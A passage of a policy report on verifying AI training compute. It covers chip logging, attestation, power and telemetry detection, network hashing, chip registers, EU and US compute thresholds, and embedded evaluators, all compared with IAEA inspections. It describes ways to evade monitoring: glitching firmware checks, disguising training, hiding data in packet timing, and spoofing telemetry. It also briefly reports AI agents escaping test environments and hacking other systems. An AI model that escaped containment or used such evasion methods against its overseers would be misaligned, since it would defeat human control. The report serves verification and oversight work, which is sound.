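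An early *flex HEGs memo* (2024) suggested that checks inside the hardware would remove the need for chip registers and even human inspections. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) brings both back. It proposes that an international body register AI chips that lack a flex HEG device, oversee the factories and test about one finished device in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, testing at that rate would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, rising to more than 99.9 per cent for 10,000 devices.

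### What people have built and measured

Nobody has yet shown that on-chip logging or counting works on a frontier training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and put on-chip metering in the group that still needs research and has no working prototype. An H100 already counts its operations, but the counters are meant for debugging, and a cheating owner could interfere with them through the firmware. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype of their device that measures a chip's power use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also relies on electrical measurements, taken from an Nvidia H200.

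Attestation is closer to practical use. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other software on the machine cannot read or alter. It can sign a statement of which software it is running, and an inspector can check the signature remotely. In tests with an H200, *EnclaveX* (2026) completed this exchange in 1.18 seconds, about 1.3 per cent longer than the hardware's built-in procedure. This is the time needed to prove how a machine is set up, not a measure of any slowdown in training.

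*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) applies the idea to chips that have no such protection. An ordinary chip does the training, and a trusted environment on another processor repeats a random selection of steps. The checks run in the background, so training does not wait for them. But the test used a single chip, and a frontier run uses many thousands that must stay synchronized.

Attestation can show what a chip did, but only while the protected software was running. The developer may have used different software at other times, so inspectors would still need to account for every chip's hours. Otherwise, they would miss a secret run on chips that reported nothing.

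The guarantee processor's overhead has only been calculated. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the data an H100 exchanges with neighbouring chips over their fast links would take computing power equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's own, and that encrypting all traffic to its memory would take about 11 per cent. They guess that developers would normally accept an overhead of 1 or 2 per cent, perhaps 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent only with high-level political support.

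### Chips already in use

Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Governments might not be able to find them all, let alone modify them. Inspectors therefore can't be sure of detecting training runs small enough to be done on these chips. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, 10,000 unmonitored chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days and 10^26 in about 290.

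One option is to wait for old chips to become obsolete. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building guarantee processors into new chips and displacing the older ones from frontier work would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the time a manufacturer began. Retrofitting would be faster. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought engineers could design and test one version of a retrofitted device in under two years and then attach it to existing chips. But such a device is easier to disconnect than one inside the chip, and inspectors would have to find the chips first.

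### Tampering

A chip's owner can tamper with it in private for as long as they like. One known attack replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage just as the chip checks the manufacturer's signature, so that it accepts the fake firmware. Shavit expected a determined state to defeat such protections, and relied on inspectors to find the physical damage afterwards.

Makers of security hardware already sell enclosures with a fine conducting mesh that detects drilling or cutting and triggers the deletion of secret keys. Petrie and Aarne knew of four products with the highest American security rating and no publicly known break, but they still judged that states could probably defeat the best ones. To escape detection, a state would have to do it thousands of times without leaving a mark on any chip in the inspector's sample. Ansari therefore argues for the standard that the IAEA applies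 to its seals, which only have to reveal tampering. That is enough to verify what a chip has done. Hardware that is also meant to prevent future runs has to disable the chip before an attacker can get past the controls, and such hardware is much harder to build.

Repairs are another difficulty, because chips in large clusters fail so often that technicians would regularly need to open enclosures that are supposed to stay shut. Each opening would break continuity of knowledge for the chips inside unless an inspector attended. The data centre could avoid these openings by leaving failed chips in place and keeping spares.

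### Keeping the developer's secrets

A training transcript contains almost everything a competitor would want to steal, so Shavit would let the developer hand over only hashes at first. For the re-run, the developer would load the real data and weights into a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides had checked and cut off from outside networks. The cluster would report only whether the transcript had passed. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" for rival states. The cluster would also need chips similar to the developer's, so each type of chip might need its own cluster.

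A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, could in principle remove the need for the cluster. In 2023, Shavit considered such methods far too slow for large training runs, as did Choi and colleagues, and OVIG still describes them as computationally demanding for large models. In November 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* listed seven problems that researchers have to solve before verifiable AI is practical.

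Guarantee processors would keep the secrets on the developer's site, but a device that someone else may have designed would have access to them. A state might fear that the device had a backdoor for spying or for shutting down its chips. Aarne and Petrie propose a published design that every side can examine, or two processors from rival blocs that must agree before any data leaves the enclosure. In their illustration, using two processors raises the added cost from 5 per cent to 10 per cent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes putting the recording equipment on the network cables, so that neither side has to trust a processor inside the cluster.

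## Monitoring a data centre from outside the chips

A verifier who does not trust a developer's chips can measure the electricity entering the building and the data passing in and out. The IAEA does something similar at CANDU reactors, where it has its own detectors beside the core so that it doesn't have to rely on the operator's instruments.

Two long reports describe how this could work for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) was written mostly at the American research institute RAND. Scher and Thiergart wrote the other for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. Both teams assume that a state may be the one cheating, and Scher and Thiergart consider a government willing to spend billions of dollars on evading the checks.

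### Four claims and six layers

Baker and colleagues started from a framework that the IAEA uses and adapted it to AI. Companies would confidentially declare their large clusters and what they used them for. A verifier, which could be another government or an international body, would then check four claims:

1. The developer really did the work it declared.
2. That work complied with the rules.
3. The declared clusters did no other large job.
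4. The developer has no large cluster that it failed to declare.

A developer needs only one false claim to go undetected, so the system is only about as reliable as its weakest check. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3, 5,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each is meant to cover all four claims by itself, so that one can fail without bringing down the rest:

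- security features inside the chips, such as the logs that Shavit proposed
- taps on the network cables
- sensors such as power meters, combined with re-running samples of the declared work
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

The layers that depend on people need little new technology and could start soonest. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a project like these might be hard to keep secret. But nobody knows how reliable these methods would be against a small, loyal team, and developers will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

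### Finding and counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which are likely to contain AI chips, and a developer can spread one training run over several.

Each data centre would register its chips, along with their owners and location. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and check that a random sample of the registered ones is present. Between visits, cameras and joint monitoring of the doors would maintain continuity of knowledge.

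Chips could also help prove where they are. A chip would reply to signals from servers in known places, and the delay would limit how far away the chip could be. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. But each chip needs a secret key to prove that it sent the reply. Anyone who extracted the key could reply from somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect the key from a capable state.

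They rated all the methods in this table highly feasible.

| Method | What it would show | Time needed (Scher and Thiergart) |
|---|---|---|
| Register of owners and locations | Where the declared chips should be | Less than 1 year |
| Counting and identifying chips on site | Whether they are there | Less than 1 year |
| Monitoring doors and perimeter | Whether anyone moves chips in or out | Less than 2 years |
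| Timing replies from chips | Roughly where a chip is | 2–4 years |
| Seals and packaging that reveal tampering | Whether someone has opened the hardware | 1–5 years |

The hardest part would be the first count of AI chips. Millions already exist, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where they are. If a developer kept some off the register from the start, inspectors would be in the same position as with Iran's centrifuges.

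### Building plans, cameras and seals

Baker and colleagues would borrow the IAEA's practice of design information verification. Inspectors compare a plant's plans with the building, including during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. In a data centre, they would look for rooms that could hold an undeclared cluster. The plans would also show where power lines and data cables enter, which the verifier needs to know before placing meters. The Oak Ridge researchers similarly listed the openings around the core for molten-salt reactors.

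Data centres already have security cameras, but Scher and Thiergart expect that international inspectors would install their own and point them at the chips to see whether anyone adds, removes or tampers with hardware. A seal on a rack would show whether someone had opened it since the last visit.

Cameras and seals cannot show what a chip is computing, just as a camera at a CANDU reactor cannot count fuel bundles. Baker and colleagues therefore treat cameras, building checks and satellite images as supplements to the six layers. Ansari considers on-site inspection ready to use now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously.

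### Recording or limiting network traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a device that would sit between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute a hash of each group of data packets passing through and send the verifier only the hashes. The developer would keep the original data. Later the verifier would choose some of the hashes, and the developer would have to produce the matching data and show, in a secure facility, that the declared work generates it. The sampling works as it does for chips, so checking 3,200 records would give a 96 per cent chance of catching a developer who had misreported one in a thousand.

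The device would also rewrite the optional parts of each packet and release packets on a fixed schedule, because a developer could hide messages in those parts or in the packets' timing. Even so, in the worst case, a developer with 200,000 chips generating text at full capacity could still smuggle out a 1-terabyte model, about the size of Beam's weights, in less than three days. Because the device records only what enters and leaves, a developer could also train a secret model and use it inside the building without leaving any trace in the hashes.

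Taps on the cables between chips would reveal more about the work the chips are doing. However, some of these connections are proprietary or packaged with the chips, so Baker and colleagues think the strongest version of this monitoring would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic instead. In a large training run, the chips have to pool their results, usually after every step, whereas chips serving customers mostly send out text. A data centre could group its chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to everything else.

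Suppose that each chip generates 2,000 tokens a second and each token takes up 200 bytes once packaged for the internet. A pod then needs to send about 50 megabytes a second. Pooling the results of one training step for a model the size of Beam, at two bytes per weight, would require it to send about 1 terabyte. At that rate, this would take more than five hours, while a whole step on Meta's system takes about 20 seconds.

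Inspectors could check such a limit by looking at the cables and networking equipment, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing technology. But it could prevent permitted uses that need more data, such as generating video, and would become less effective if developers found ways to train with less communication.

### Using energy to limit hidden work

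Every operation uses energy, so a power meter reading sets an upper limit on how much computation took place. The limit is loose because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's operating speed, all of which the operator controls. Suppose the declared work could have used anywhere from 80 to 120 units of energy. If the meter reads 120, up to 40 units may have gone into something else.

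Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading could not rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed. Their measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave a worst-case share of 1.16. The share can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. It fell to 0.059 under the tightest set of extra restrictions, which included letting the verifier re-run the declared work.

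If the same share applied to a very large site such as Colossus 2, a developer could still hide enough computation to reach 10^26 FLOP in about a week.

Baker and colleagues pair re-running work with metering power because the two methods check different things. Re-running can confirm declared inference as well as declared training if the developer has kept the inputs and settings. It cannot expose an undeclared job, but if the declared jobs are genuine and explain nearly all the energy and chip time, little is left over for a secret one. The verifier would be suspicious if the declared jobs ran unnecessarily slowly, or if the chips used more power than those jobs needed.

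### Telling training from inference

During inference, a chip runs data forwards through the model. In training, it also works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. Memory speed limits the update more than arithmetic does, so the chip's power draw briefly dips.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They ran 17 open models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their software could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy from five seconds of data.

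The researchers then disguised the training in four ways and tested the software on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, it caught 48 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, and at least 98 per cent once they added a rule to detect the dip. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

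#### Readings that chips already provide

A verifier could use telemetry, the readings that chips already report, instead of installing probes. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine of these readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Collecting them did not measurably slow the chips or reveal any weights or data. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, their software identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent against the hardest disguises when the software had seen no examples of them.

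A cloud company could use this method on its customers now, because they don't control the system that reports the readings. An operator who owns the chips controls that system and could replay old readings or invent new ones. Whitlock and Trask faced the same problem when they proposed using a reactor's own operating data. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore hold for an untrusted owner only if the chips have tamper-resistant reporting, which someone would have to develop.

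#### Comparing a chip with its own declared work

Scher and Thiergart proposed a different test, in which inspectors would get temporary access to the code, confirm that the chips were doing permitted work, and record the power they drew. The inspectors would then monitor only the power, and investigate if it stopped matching the recording.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports a test of this on one H200. The software learned from examples of inference and idling, but not of training. It still detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically three seconds after they began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This gives only a very rough rate, but at that rate 100,000 probes would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier would therefore have to combine readings from many chips before sending anyone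 to investigate.

An alarm would mean that a chip was doing something undeclared, which might not be training. The paper compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which requires an explanation but does not prove a violation.

The method depends on the original recording. If the recording leaves out a type of declared work, the monitor usually raises alarms whenever the chip does that work, which alerts the verifier to the problem. But the monitor can learn to treat training as normal, and raise no alarm, if the operator trains a model while the verifier is making the recording. The verifier therefore has to witness the recording and should periodically test the monitor with known training work. The recording also needs to cover more than one session, because a monitor based on a few minutes of inference wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

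#### One meter for a whole building

A single meter on the building's power supply would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. The chips in a training run compute together and then exchange results together, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, adapted a sonar method that can follow this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. With a full day of readings, it detected at least 87 per cent of runs that used the best disguise they tried.

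These results come from simulated power data. The simulated runs cycled roughly once a second, whereas the 20-second steps on Meta's system may produce a slower rhythm. The method needs testing on a real building.

In small-scale training, a developer who used the best disguise needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute, or roughly two to four times as much, to get equally good results. That would discourage a company, but Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a banned run take more than 100 times as long, because a determined state might accept much greater inefficiency.

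### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Even a perfect detector of training would miss most of a reinforcement learning run like Beam's, because the chips that generate practice attempts are doing inference. The papers on telemetry and power describe no tests on reinforcement learning, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well these methods would detect it.

Chips that can do only inference would not solve this, because they could still generate the attempts. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, published in March 2026, notes a growing market for chips that specialise in inference and suggests designing some that are incapable of training. A pod with slow outside connections could also generate the attempts, because they are mostly text, although new weights would take a long time to reach it.

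Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining but acknowledge that agreements may later have to cover inference and training after pretraining. Baker and colleagues' approach covers these better, because developers would have to account for all large-scale computing, whatever its type. A developer would declare the practice attempts as part of the training run, and the verifier would add their computing to the run's total.

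A dishonest developer might declare practice attempts as ordinary service to customers. The verifier could look at where the text goes, since answers to customers leave the building, while practice attempts go to the trainer, which sends back new weights. If the chips generated far more text than left the building, the developer would have to explain the difference. The difference could be innocent, since companies also run models for their own staff. Text that reaches customers may also still become training material, as it does at Cursor.

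### Protecting secrets

A verifier who re-runs a developer's work needs the developer's weights, code and data. Scher and Thiergart expect that if states were negotiating over AI, these would be among a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the locations of its nuclear weapons.

Baker and colleagues would do the re-running in a trusted cluster, as Shavit proposed, and divide control of it. The verifier would supply and operate the chips, so that it could trust the results. The developer would control the surrounding room, including the cables and anything staff took out, so that only the agreed result left. Human inspectors could ask better questions if they saw more, but each additional answer would reveal more information. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspecting, because someone could erase their memory afterwards.

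A probe that is good at detecting training may also pick up trade secrets. Researchers have worked out the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. To limit this risk, Baker and colleagues propose using simple devices with published designs and keeping them off the internet. The developer could take apart a random sample of the devices. An optical splitter in the network device would also give the developer a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the developer could confirm that it consisted only of hashes.

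A list of data centres could also help an enemy choose targets. Iran has raised this objection to telling the IAEA about its uranium. Baker and colleagues reply that, despite a similar risk, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

### Readiness and cost

Most of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of work. Where the technology isn't ready, they would use more intrusive physical inspections instead.

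The network device might be the cheapest to try. Its designers think a demonstration version would cost about as much as a few engineers' pay for a few months. Deployment would be a much bigger job, since Baker and colleagues think every AI chip in a data centre might need its own sensor or network tap to keep margins of error small. That would mean making and installing millions of them. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. They estimate that replacing insecure chips would cost far more, about $120 billion for 4 million chips at $30,000 each. The research funding they found was tiny by comparison, at $4.1 million in 2024 for the guarantee processors described earlier and an expected $2–10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms in general.

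If governments wanted an agreement before the equipment was ready, they could fall back on switching chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require this wherever the available methods could not give enough assurance that chips were not doing prohibited work. Inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off, which is far easier than verifying what a running chip is computing. However, the owner would lose the income the chips could have produced in the meantime.

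## Current rules and evaluators inside AI companies

Governments in Europe and the United States already impose legal duties based on the amount of compute used in training, but they rely on figures from the companies that do the training. None of the laws described here requires a company to install a power meter, a network tap or a chip that keeps logs, and none provides for inspectors to count chips. The outsiders with the best view of compute records are evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2026 to let into their offices, by invitation and on terms the companies set.

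### The European Union: 10^25 FLOP and two weeks

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has the lowest current threshold and presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission from when the model meets the threshold or the developer knows that it will. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before a large pretraining run begins, so an honest company would notify at about the start of training. A company that waited until it crossed the threshold could train for two more weeks before notifying officials. In that time, Colossus 2 could perform about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP at the faster rate estimated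 earlier, or 140 times the threshold.

The guidelines count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as pretraining. Including reinforcement learning could determine whether the rules apply to Beam. Its pretraining took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold, but its main reinforcement learning run used 2.2 times as many chip-days. If the chips did as much arithmetic per day as in pretraining, the two stages would total about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30 per cent, so an honest developer in that position could report a number above or below the threshold.

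A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, so the limit is higher for models trained with more compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure, the limit for a model in the systemic-risk class is a third of 10^25 FLOP. A company that started from another developer's checkpoint, trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, could add almost 3 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider, which is about three times the threshold for a new model. Colossus 2 could supply that much compute in about seven hours.

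Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. It can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and it can fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The documents must give the training compute, the training time and the energy used, so an official could check one figure against another, although the company would supply all three.

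The Act sets no timetable for evaluations, but the Commission may start one if a company's documents are inadequate or a systemic risk needs investigating. The Commission's first big cases look likely to come from accidents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) says some lawyers think the Act does not cover such testing because it exempts research.

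A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closer to oversight during training. Companies that sign it choose trigger points during a model's development at which they will run lighter evaluations. They may define these points by training compute, and they do both the counting and the evaluating themselves.

### California and New York: 10^26 operations

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law covers a company once it starts a run that it intends to take past that threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most duties under the law.

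These large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. By default, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

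The IAEA's timeliness goal for irradiated fuel is also three months, but an IAEA inspector checks the evidence. In California the company writes the summary itself, and the law does not require it to report how much compute it used. The company must disclose whether it used outside evaluators, but it does not have to use any. In 2024 the governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required annual independent audits.

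New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's law more closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

### Why evaluators moved inside

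Outside evaluators used to test mainly the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they are working against their developers, also points out that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't judge from a copy of the model.

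METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already run a broader exercise. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The exercise lasted a month, and METR intended to repeat it periodically instead of tying it to model releases.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

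### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic has given six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls within them (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). These terms are better than the previous ones, under which Anthropic could have vetoed the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* altogether, although it made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

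The first large assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The METR team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, including figures on training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

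To reach that last conclusion, METR had to see how Anthropic's training compute had changed over time, which outsiders rarely can. But it relied on Anthropic's records and took no measurements itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that Anthropic could also decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR disclosed this but had not yet reached a conclusion about that division.

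The public can see even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. It also considers compute and training information commercially sensitive, so it would probably be reluctant to let an evaluator publish a training run's compute and the evidence for it.

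Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full version. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the report, but that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

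Some critics doubt that METR could act as a check even if nothing were redacted. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Such ties do exist. METR disclosed that one member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR has still disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR could not make Anthropic act on that view.

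### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. Each has a narrower task than METR's team at Anthropic.

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring logs.
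- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

METR's assignment is the most relevant to verifying training, because the models' attempts at tasks used most of the chips in Beam's main run. If METR could sample checkpoints and attempts from the whole run, it would have much of what an inspector needs to estimate the compute. But OpenAI has asked METR to look for misbehaviour, and METR will see only the run the two have agreed on, so it could not rule out another run on other chips.

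Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

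OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists responsible disclosure periods among its protocols, which let OpenAI ask assessors to delay publication. Unlike a redaction, which permanently hides part of a finding, a delay matters most if the finding could still affect a run in progress. At a site as fast as Colossus 2, a training run could finish during even a short delay.

The terms also restrict conversations with staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz quotes these terms and welcomes the programme, but considers it well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the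 research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Anthropic also concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them. It aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support these evaluators.

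### How IAEA inspectors differ

Anthropic compares its arrangement with resident bank examiners. IAEA inspectors are a more demanding comparison, even though they don't always spend more time on site. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, or about 140 person-days, which is nearly three times the routine inspection time that the comprehensive safeguards agreement allows at a reactor in a year.

The IAEA keeps inspectors on site almost continuously only at certain plants, such as large ones that process plutonium in bulk. At these plants, the safeguards agreement allows up to 30 × √E person-days of inspection a year, where E is the inventory or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in kilograms of plutonium. A plant that separated 8,000 kg a year could receive about 2,700 person-days, enough for seven inspectors every day. The inspectors watch transfers and take their own measurements and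 samples, so they do not have to rely on the operator's figures.

| | IAEA, under a comprehensive agreement | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the company or state lets them in | A binding international agreement | A voluntary commitment | A six-week contract |
| Who decides on extra access | The agreement sets the routine minimum, and the IAEA's board can demand more | Anthropic | OpenAI |
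| Who sees the full findings | IAEA staff and, where needed, the board | METR and Anthropic | Transluce, OpenAI and a committee of its foundation's board |
| What they may publish | Summaries, if the board and the state agree | Their report, minus redactions | Their report, minus redactions and anything on internal-only models |

The AI evaluators have more freedom to publish than the IAEA, which normally may not publish what it learns at a plant. Like OpenAI, states have a say in who inspects them, because they can reject an inspector the IAEA proposes. If a state keeps rejecting inspectors, however, the IAEA's director general can take the matter to the board.

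The IAEA's statute gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data and to any person" whose job involves safeguarded material. For routine inspections, the comprehensive agreement limits this access mostly to agreed points in a plant and the plant's records. It also lets the state have someone accompany the inspectors, as long as this doesn't delay them. But the agreement has no equivalent of OpenAI's rule that the company must confirm what an employee said before an assessor can report it.

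Nuclear safeguards and AI company evaluations differ most in what happens when inspectors cannot finish their work. Under the comprehensive agreement, the IAEA's board may report a state to the United Nations Security Council without proof of a diversion, if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that none has taken place. When Anthropic dropped the check on how it divided its compute, METR could only tell its readers. The IAEA's power has limits, as Iran has shown since June 2025, but a state that blocks an inspection at least has to answer to other governments. At the AI companies, the complete findings stay with the evaluators and the company, or at most reach a committee of its parent foundation. Byrne wanted something closer to the IAEA's system, in which a public body sees the evidence but doesn't publish it.

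### Proposals to pace AI development

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) turns this into an outline for legislation. Frontier companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators. The government could block risky training. After a company built a much stronger model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. White describes this wait as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei opposes a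 general pause.

The waiting period would give outsiders some of the time that the IAEA gains because spent fuel needs processing. But someone would have to verify that the company was complying, mostly by checking its inference. Evaluators would need to know what the company's researchers were using the new model for, which a training meter would not measure.

A limit on single training runs would not necessarily slow research either. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR's findings favour rules that restrict experimental compute. In one model he draws on, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubled a company's effective research labour, progress would be about 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubled its experimental compute, progress would be twice as fast. The European and American thresholds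 apply to individual models, so they can miss thousands of small experiments that together use a great deal of compute.

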